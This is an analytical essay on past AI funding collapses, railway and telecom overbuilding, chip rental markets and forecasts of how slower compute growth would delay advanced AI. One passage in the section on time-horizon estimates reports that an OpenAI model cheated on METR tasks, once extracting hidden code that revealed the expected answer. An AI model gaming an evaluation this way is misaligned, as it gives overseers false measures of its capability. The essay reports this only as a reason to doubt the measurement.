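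ALPAC (1966) recommended using machines to improve human translation. The US government then largely stopped funding machine translation for about twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996, *ALPAC*). The committee put earlier spending at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins estimates that only $12–13 million went to American research on translation. Much of the rest probably paid for computer equipment.

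Machine translation research was already declining before ALPAC reported. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, Wayne State University's until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but faults ALPAC for considering only the American government's need to read Russian. Pierce himself wanted the National Science Foundation to fund basic research on computers and language on a fairly large scale.

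### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. Lighthill (1973) supported industrial automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed attempts to unite them in a general science of intelligent machines, which mostly meant building robots.

One of his objections was that the number of possibilities a program must consider grows too fast. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, it faces 10 billion possible sequences after ten steps and 100 billion billion after twenty. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead.

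The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent review. Michie defended the work and asked for more funding, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), but he was sidelined in AI at his own university.

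Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he was not a neutral judge. A month earlier, two reviewers had told the council that Edinburgh needed a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Haigh gives no figure for the British cuts and thinks it unclear whether the report caused a wider collapse abroad.

### What changed at DARPA

The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for most American AI research. In the 1960s it gave large sums to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Carnegie Mellon with few conditions. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War and the military's influence over universities, not to disappointing results in AI.

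The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, found that DARPA's AI funding for the three universities did not "diminish much". DARPA did begin to demand more progress reports and tangible results. After the Lighthill report and a similar American review, it also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where the robot Shakey had been built.

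The cut to speech recognition was clearer. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech, and planned to continue for another five. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system at least came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure. DARPA cancelled the second five years and didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

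IBM kept working on speech recognition after DARPA withdrew its funding. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975. Their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. They later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released software that could transcribe continuous speech on a personal computer. DARPA's withdrawal slowed the work, but a program that took an hour per sentence would have been far too slow to sell however much DARPA had spent.

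### Was there a first winter at all?

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in English-language publications throughout the 1970s.

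He suspects that the numbers of students, conference attendees and research papers grew just as steadily, but he had not yet counted them when he wrote. He thinks historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

Membership and word counts measure interest in the field rather than funding. A student could join SIGART without a research grant, and a field can attract more people while funding per person falls. The National Research Council's yearly figures for federal AI funding cover only 1984 to 1988, so they don't show what happened in the 1970s. But the council found that DARPA kept funding the leading universities, which makes a general collapse in the United States less likely. It looks more like machine translation, robotics, speech research and one British laboratory suffered serious cuts in the 1970s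 while the field as a whole grew.

### The expert-systems boom

In the 1980s many companies bought expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hand-written rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, tried them on test cases and corrected the mistakes. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The first version of XCON had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

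Start-ups sold software for building such systems, and some sold Lisp machines, expensive computers with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Japan's government had launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. American researchers used fear of Japan to win public money. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help the navy manage air battles.

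The National Research Council's figures show how quickly federal funding for AI research grew:

| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $49 million | $57 million | $106 million |
| 1985 | $63 million | $94 million | $157 million |
| 1986 | $116 million | $136 million | $252 million |
| 1987 | $92 million | $165 million | $257 million |
| 1988 | $115 million | $159 million | $274 million |

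In 1984, near the start of this boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned a conference that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, the self-driving vehicles would fail, start-ups would close, companies would lose interest and researchers would rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. By the end of the decade much of this was happening, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024).

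### How the boom ended

The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987 because ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others had become fast enough to run the same programs for less money. The collapse ruined Lisp machine makers, but researchers could carry on with cheaper computers.

Expert systems were also costly to maintain, because someone had to update the rules whenever products or working practices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, well below the savings DEC claimed. Most companies had less to save, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

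DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Some of its projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA's managers had also kept changing their plans, making at least eight attempts to organise Strategic Computing, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. After about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a government initiative for supercomputers and networks.

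The cuts were more gradual than the word "collapse" implies. Federal AI funding was still at its highest in 1988, the last year in the table, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell that year from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA later funded basic AI research from a budget that also covered other work in computing. That budget fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37% before adjusting for inflation. In 1995, DARPA still had about $60 million for an applied programme that included AI.

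Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for the full ten years it had planned, until 1992. The project's researchers built working machines that could run many logical steps at once, but few companies wanted them, partly because ordinary computers had improved so much in the meantime.

### What researchers lost

Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers. Established professors mostly stayed, and Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses.

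Other measures rose during the same years. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related patents granted in the US in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, though changes in the rules on patenting algorithms probably explain some of the increase. In South Korea, AI funding and publications grew steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Some work also continued under other names. Companies called their rule-based programs "business logic", and many researchers preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" to "AI". The drop in conference attendance and mentions of AI therefore overstates how much research stopped. But the field's bad reputation outlasted the budget cuts. Hutchins recalls that for years after ALPAC, people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation.

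### Neural networks in the lean years

Today's AI descends from neural networks, which had fallen out of favour before the first supposed winter. In the late 1950s the US Navy funded an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Major funding for neural networks was hard to find in the 1970s and early 1980s, according to the Wikipedia article *AI winter*.

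Adding more layers removes this limitation but makes it harder to work out which connections caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised backpropagation, which solves this by tracing the error back through the layers. Interest in neural networks revived around the time expert systems began to disappoint. In 1988 DARPA proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years.

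Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, paid for the first prominent application. Its researchers, including Yann LeCun, trained neural networks on examples from the US Postal Service to read handwritten digits. They also worked on specialised chips. By 1996 their system was in commercial machines that read cheques. Meanwhile Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives government money and donations, funded a programme that he led.

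Neural networks remained a minority interest until companies saw better results. In 2009 Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft. Within a few months, he and two students matched a speech-recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2012 he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network called AlexNet. They trained it in under a week on two video-game graphics cards that together cost about $1,000.

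To see whether money or computing power had held the field back, suppose that the price of computing halves every two years. The hardware for AlexNet would have cost about $2 million in 1990:

$1,000 × 2^(22 ÷ 2) ≈ $2 million

DARPA could have afforded that for one laboratory, but not for dozens of groups to try out ideas, most of which would have failed. A group with ten times the usual budget could have had the same computing power only about 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 years earlier, around 2005, because the price halved about every two years.

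AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which came from ImageNet, a collection that researchers gathered from the web and first presented in 2009. Better-funded researchers might have started collecting photographs and found some of AlexNet's other methods sooner. More money could plausibly have brought the breakthrough forward by several years, but probably not by decades, because computing and the web had to grow first.

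### Did the cuts slow progress, or follow it?

Funders usually cut AI research after it had disappointed them, so slow progress after a cut wasn't necessarily caused by the cut. The Mansfield Amendment comes closest to a test of the effect, because Congress passed it for reasons other than disappointment with AI. But it changed the kind of work DARPA funded more than the amount of funding, so it provides little evidence of what happens when funding disappears.

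Some projects fell short even though they kept their funding. Japan funded the Fifth Generation project to the end. Cyc, an American attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules, began in 1983 and never stopped. It has about 30 million rules but didn't achieve the general understanding its founder hoped for, partly because its researchers couldn't make so much knowledge consistent. More money for expert systems in 1990 would probably have paid for more work of this kind.

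It is harder to tell how much the loss of funding after 1966 delayed machine translation. IBM greatly improved it in the late 1980s by using statistics from large collections of translated text. Researchers in 1966 had neither the text in electronic form nor the computers to process it, so continued government funding might have achieved little at first. But it would have kept experienced people in the field, and some of them might have tried statistics before IBM did.

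Money mattered most when a promising method already existed and needed a few more years of work. Speech recognition was in that position in 1976, and IBM's support limited the damage from funding cuts. It also helped that some researchers ignored the fashion. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in expert systems made room for new ideas after 1990, including the statistical methods that replaced rules. A funding collapse today would come while the leading approach is still improving, so its effects would probably be closer to those of the speech cuts than to those of the end of expert systems.

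### What is different now

According to Haigh, early AI depended heavily on government funders because a few laboratories did most of the work, their computers were expensive, and for decades they produced almost nothing that a business could sell. The laboratories had to persuade sponsors that spectacular success was close. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

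The biggest difference between the earlier collapses and today is that AI then lacked products. AI now brings in tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, and an official who loses faith in it can't cancel that revenue. In 1988 the Defense Department provided about 84% of federal AI funding, and federal agencies paid for the vast majority of university research in computing, according to the National Research Council. Today the money comes from several very large companies, their customers, and lenders and shareholders in many countries. Governments that fear a foreign rival, as the United States feared Japan, might also provide funding.

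Public money couldn't replace what companies spend now, though. The $274 million of federal funding in 1988 is roughly $750 million in today's money, about a thousandth of the four hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026. Investors also tend to lose confidence together, as they did this autumn. A few laboratories still do most of the frontier research, their computers are far more expensive than before, and OpenAI still needs investors to believe in revenue it hasn't earned.

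Computing also kept getting cheaper during the earlier AI winters because people outside AI were buying it. Offices bought workstations and personal computers, and gamers bought the graphics cards that Hinton's students later used. AI is now one of the main uses of advanced chips, so a collapse in AI spending would remove much of the money that pays for developing better ones.

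## What would happen to chips and data centres if investment collapsed?

If investment in AI collapsed, the chips companies had already bought would still exist. Companies would buy fewer new ones, some owners would have to sell, and the spare computing power might go to different people. The earlier railway and telecommunications booms left far more equipment than customers wanted at the time.

### Britain's railways in the 1840s

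Between 1844 and 1848 the British Parliament approved 9,768 miles of new railway, when the country had about 2,000 miles in service. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, describes the episode in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Companies invested about £158 million from 1845 to 1850, including £43.9 million, or 7.3% of Britain's GDP, in the peak year of 1847. The four hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, so the railway boom at its peak was about three times as large relative to its economy.

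The new railway lines cost about 50% more and earned 30% to 40% less than their promoters had forecast. Many of them served thinly populated districts or duplicated older routes. Campbell and Turner (2015) calculated in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* that about two thirds of the stretches of track in the 1843 network had no alternative rail route, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches still lacked one. Railway shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

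Railway investment fell 78% from 1847 to 1852, but the network still grew from 3,945 miles to 7,336. Companies had spent so much on half-built lines that they preferred to finish them and earn a little. Nearly half the mileage Parliament had approved was unfinished or never started. Revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to a low of £1,833 in 1848 and didn't recover until 1856, so demand took about eight years to catch up.

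Larger railway companies ended up with many of the lines. The London and North Western, formed from several big companies and some smaller ones, had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England by the end of 1850. These buyers didn't get bargains, because many had bought or leased lines in the expectation of high profits, often guaranteeing the previous owners a fixed dividend. The sellers therefore did well, and the buyers' shareholders took the losses.

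Campbell and Turner argue that the railway managers weren't foolish to expand. The companies might all have been better off if none had built more track, but a company that didn't build while its rivals did would have lost traffic to them. AI companies have a similar reason to keep buying chips even if they doubt that the industry as a whole will earn its money back.

### Telecom networks, 1996 to 2002

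After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, companies rushed to lay fibre-optic cable. The Business Times puts spending on telecom networks in the late 1990s at roughly $500 billion, while Odlyzko puts the new American long-distance fibre networks alone at around $100 billion. Much of the money was borrowed, and telecom companies had debts of $650 billion when the crash came, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies*.

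People in the industry claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, which would mean growth of about 16x a year. It was really growing about 2x a year, as the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, later explained. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko compares supply and demand on American long-distance routes from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Companies laid five times as much fibre, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data:

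5 × 100 = 500 times the capacity

Demand grew only about fourfold, so potential capacity outgrew it by a factor of 125.

Most of the fibre was "dark", with no equipment attached to send data. In 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% was active. The bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9% was in use worldwide, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). These figures exaggerate the waste, because companies deliberately lay spare fibre to avoid digging up the street again. An estimate in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* put traffic at 5% to 15% of what the internet's main routes could carry when fully equipped.

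If traffic doubles every year, a network that is 10% full takes a little over three years to fill, and a 125-fold gap between capacity and traffic takes about seven years to close. Companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade, according to Communications of the ACM, and much of the old fibre was still unused when the decade ended.

More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt, and buyers later got their networks for a small fraction of their original cost. Global Crossing had $25.5 billion in assets when it failed, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. In 2003, a company owned by Singapore's state investment fund bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

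Equipment makers suffered much more than the telecom industry as a whole, whose revenue kept rising. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year, and the fibre maker Corning cut 12,000 jobs. AI's suppliers may be similarly exposed. NDTV Profit reported that by late November 2026 SK Hynix's shares had fallen about 65% from their high, even though its sales were booming.

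### Perez's theory of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez drew a general pattern from episodes like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). During an installation period, investors hoping for quick gains pay for more infrastructure than anyone can use yet, until a crash ends the period. After a recession and a change in regulation, a deployment period begins, in which ordinary businesses learn to use the infrastructure and the benefits spread. Britain's railways fit this pattern well, since their shares hit bottom in 1849 and the economy then grew quickly for about 25 years. Economists still argue about how much of that growth the railways caused.

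A serious criticism of Perez's theory is that it rests on only five technological revolutions, with dates flexible enough to fit almost any crash. Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. The first was about half the size of the second, and the third added about as much track as the second (Odlyzko, 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*). It isn't obvious why the crash of the 1840s should separate installation from wide use, especially as passenger numbers nearly tripled during that decade's expansion. Perez later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of a single turning point. If two crashes eight years apart can count as one, the theory can't be used to tell whether a fall in AI shares is the turning point or just an interruption.

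### Chips age faster than track

Perez's pattern also requires infrastructure that lasts until customers are ready for it. Track and fibre last for decades, but The Business Times estimates that an AI chip may stay profitable for only two to five years, and investors disagree about even that. If demand for AI took eight years to recover, as demand for railways did, almost all the chips bought before the crash would be obsolete by then. Chips also lose value while unused, unlike fibre that could be left under a street until someone paid to connect it. That is why Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was worried in 2025 about having chips in storage that he couldn't plug in.

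The buildings and power connections, which account for about a quarter of the cost of an AI data centre, would keep their value much longer than the chips. Suppose a company bought a bankrupt data centre cheaply and filled it with new chips four years after the crash. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same power supply would support 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8 times as much computing as before. Telecom companies did something similar when they attached better equipment to fibre already in the ground.

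The new owner would also avoid the years of waiting for permits, electrical transformers and a grid connection. AI construction could recover faster than it first grew if chipmakers still had the factories to supply it. Trained AI models don't wear out, so companies could keep using the best model from before the crash.

### How the stock of chips would change

Suppose AI companies buy 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 units of computing power in five successive years, and that each chip lasts five years. At the end they have:

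5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 155 units

If they buy 160 units in the sixth year and retire the oldest 5, the stock doubles to 310. If investment collapses and they buy only 40:

155 − 5 + 40 = 190 units

The stock still grows by 23%, even though purchases are half what they were the year before. The table continues the example for four more years. In the last column, companies spend the same amount each year after the collapse, but each dollar buys 1.7x as much computing power as the year before.

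| Year | Stock if purchases keep doubling | Stock if companies buy 40 units a year | Stock if spending stays flat but chips improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 310 | 190 | 190 |
| 7 | 620 | 220 | 248 |
| 8 | 1,240 | 240 | 344 |
| 9 | 2,480 | 240 | 500 |
| 10 | 4,960 | 200 | 754 |

One bad year does limited damage, but several in a row do much more. With purchases of 40 units a year, the stock's growth slows to 16%, then 9%, then zero. In the tenth year the stock shrinks by 17%, because the 80 units from the last year of the boom reach the end of their lives. If chips keep improving, the stock grows 31% in the seventh year and 51% in the tenth, but is still less than a sixth of what it would have been without the collapse.

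Halving the computing power purchased from one year to the next would take a very severe collapse in investment. If each dollar buys 1.7x as much as the year before, spending would have to fall by 71% in a single year. By comparison, British railway investment took five years to fall by 78%. Even without outside money, the hyperscalers could at first pay for most of their planned 2026 spending.

Owners could soften the effect by keeping old chips longer. If nobody retired any chips after the fifth year, buying 40 units a year would bring the stock to 355 by the tenth year instead of 200. Owners would have good reason to keep them, since an H100 uses only about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour.

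### What rental prices show

Rents for AI chips have already fallen sharply once, during the boom. Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud costs, found that one H100 rental was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. This may be an extreme case because prices vary widely between regions, but Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared*.

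Then chips became scarce again. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. With $1 million, a university group could have rented about 67 chips for a year at the lower price, but only about 49 at the higher one.

Falling share prices don't make chips cheaper to rent as long as customers still want them. Rents were still high when AI shares began to fall in October 2026. H100s cost 35% more to rent than in January and the newer H200s 160% more, according to figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. Investors in AI companies have an interest in publishing such figures, but Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that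 the neocloud Nebius had also just raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour.

In November the market weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* relayed the details. One executive said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Another had just agreed rents up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to pass on capacity they had already leased.

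Hourly prices changed much less. The rent for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. It then rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, while the rent for the more expensive B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Executives' accounts of private deals are weak evidence that multi-year rents have fallen. But such a fall would matter more than a dip in hourly rents, because it would show that companies expect chips to stay plentiful. Some of the surplus may be servers that sellers can no longer easily send to Southeast Asia.

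### Who would get the spare capacity

Cheap rents would help people with ideas but few chips, such as university researchers and small start-ups. They could run more experiments on the same budget, though probably not the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of closely connected chips.

A frontier lab could also move idle chips to research. Suppose a lab has 100 chips on long contracts and uses 50 for customers and 50 for research. If customers' use falls by 40%, the lab can move 20 chips and give its researchers 40% more computing power. But it has to keep paying for those chips with less revenue, and it may prefer to give some up. NOWnews reports that Anthropic and Google can cancel their contracts for SpaceX's computing power with 90 days' notice after an initial period.

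Richer companies could buy the chips, buildings and power connections of failed ones and hire their staff. Alphabet has enough savings to do this on a large scale. Governments could too, as Singapore's did indirectly with Global Crossing, although the United States might not let foreign governments buy its AI data centres. A good research team might work faster after moving to a company with more chips.

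All this assumes that serving customers leaves chips to spare. In November 2026, paid use of large models, measured in tokens, rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If each token needed as much computing as before, the lab in the example would need 90 of its 100 chips for customers, leaving 10 for research. If the computing needed for each token fell as fast as the price, customers would need 55 chips, leaving 45 for research. Research loses chips in both cases because serving customers brings in money immediately.

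One month of unusually fast growth doesn't establish a trend, but even slower growth in customer demand would leave less computing power for research if the supply of chips stopped growing. Suppose the stock stays at 240 units, split equally at first between research and customers, and customers need 20% more each year. The amount left for research falls from 120 units to 96 after one year, 67 after two and 33 after three.

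Whether research gains or loses chips therefore depends on why investment collapsed. If customers lost interest in AI, chips would be plentiful and cheap, but labs would have less revenue to pay for research. If investors lost patience while AI use kept growing, chips would stay scarce and frontier labs would probably have less computing power for research. Internet traffic also kept growing after the telecom crash, but the networks had room for years of growth. AI has much less spare capacity, since SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out in early 2026, and the surplus reported in November is recent and may not last. After an investor-led collapse, rents might not fall enough for universities and start-ups to make up for the computing power that frontier labs lost.

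## How much later would AGI come if compute grew more slowly?

Forecasters need a measure of AI progress to estimate how many years a compute slowdown would delay AGI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months.

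### From compute to time horizon

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an AI's time horizon depends only on its effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency). Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and good ideas get harder to find as they use up the easy ones:

Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

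Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If experimental compute (E) stays flat while algorithmic efficiency (A) improves, progress slows. Steady progress requires E^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. An earlier estimate for OpenAI put λ/β at about 0.95, which implies that the two grow at almost the same rate.

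Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 0.454 of a doubling to the time horizon, making it 37% longer. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow 4x a year, which is two doublings:

0.454 × (2 + 0.95 × 2) ≈ 1.8 doublings of the time horizon a year

That is one doubling every 6.8 months, close to METR's trend. If compute grows only 2x a year, both 2s in the brackets become 1s and the horizon doubles every 13.6 months. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon because developers have less compute for training and also find better algorithms more slowly.

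This works only if the 0.454 figure stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it has, because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If each doubling of compute had produced less effect than the last, the horizon's growth would have slowed.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

They tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing large and small ones shows the effect of extra training compute. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

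Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (an R-squared of 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

The fit is good, but the test covers only two model families, and the same models appear several times with different benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues measured Llama's horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other test scores. The forecasts also apply the result to models far larger than any in the test.

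A slightly flattening curve fitted the data even better, with an R-squared of 0.972. If that curve is right, each doubling of compute improves AI less than the last, so slower compute growth would delay AI that can do one-week tasks at 50% success by seven years instead of two.

### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues base their main forecast on OpenAI's spending plan, as reported in September 2025. In that plan, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast that AI will reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. The delay for 80% success is seven years, because that level takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins.

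The effect is easier to see in a simpler example. Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months, roughly its pace since 2024. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year's is about 2,000:

4 × log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 13.5 months

4 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 28 months

If slower compute growth halves the horizon's growth rate from today, these waits double to 27 and 56 months. AI would then reach one-month tasks just over a year later and one-year tasks more than two years later.

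The table starts in December 2026 and assumes that a four-month doubling needs compute to grow 4x a year. Growth of 1.5x is Todd's pessimistic case, and Epoch AI's estimate of longer construction times implies about the same rate.

| Growth of compute | Time horizon doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 4 months | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 2x a year | 8 months | early 2029 | summer 2031 |
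| 1.5x a year | 14 months | autumn 2030 | late 2034 |

The length of the delay depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. If compute grew 4x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5x a year after that, AI would be able to do one-year tasks in early 2030, only about nine months later than without the slowdown, because most of the necessary progress would already have been made by the end of 2028.

A temporary slump would delay AGI less than a lasting one. Two years at half the usual growth produce one year's worth of progress, so every later goal slips by a year, or less if companies then catch up. A severe collapse would cause a longer delay. In the earlier example where chip spending falls 71% in one year and then stays flat, the stock of chips grows from 155 units to 754 in five years. That is 2.3 doublings, compared with five if the stock had doubled every year. If research kept its share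 of the chips, AI would end those five years about 2.7 years behind.

A slowdown in compute growth would delay AGI the most if AGI is still far away when the slowdown begins. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by about 2029, it will take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in training compute. If AGI needs another increase that large, the slowdown could delay it by decades.

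### Where to start counting

The starting figure of 16 hours is uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour horizon instead of a 16-hour one brings every date in the table's first row forward by about five months.

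AI does much worse on companies' real work. In November OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

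Naam finds that the benchmark figures are more than 30 times higher than the real ones. Part of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time that a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Timing alone can't explain the whole gap, but real tasks are also messier, and success on them is harder to check.

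At 80% success, going from 16-minute tasks to one-month tasks takes more than nine doublings. AI would reach one-month tasks in early 2030 if each doubling took four months, and in early 2033 if each took eight. The same slowdown in compute therefore causes a delay of about three years instead of one, because more doublings are needed.

Naam argues that even this is too optimistic, because success on real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores. But OpenAI's figures show fairly fast progress. Its agents now succeed at 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long. Their horizon has therefore more than doubled since then, unless staff started giving them easier tasks.

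### Does progress really follow compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the supply of compute for experiments limits the search for better algorithms, however many researchers a company has. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If their number keeps growing at its usual rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model leaves out the possibility that AI improves its own software fast enough to speed up progress without more chips.

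There are signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra compute as the explanation.

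If METR is right, the model overstates how much a shortage of chips would slow Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. That would be closer to what Whitfill and colleagues expect.

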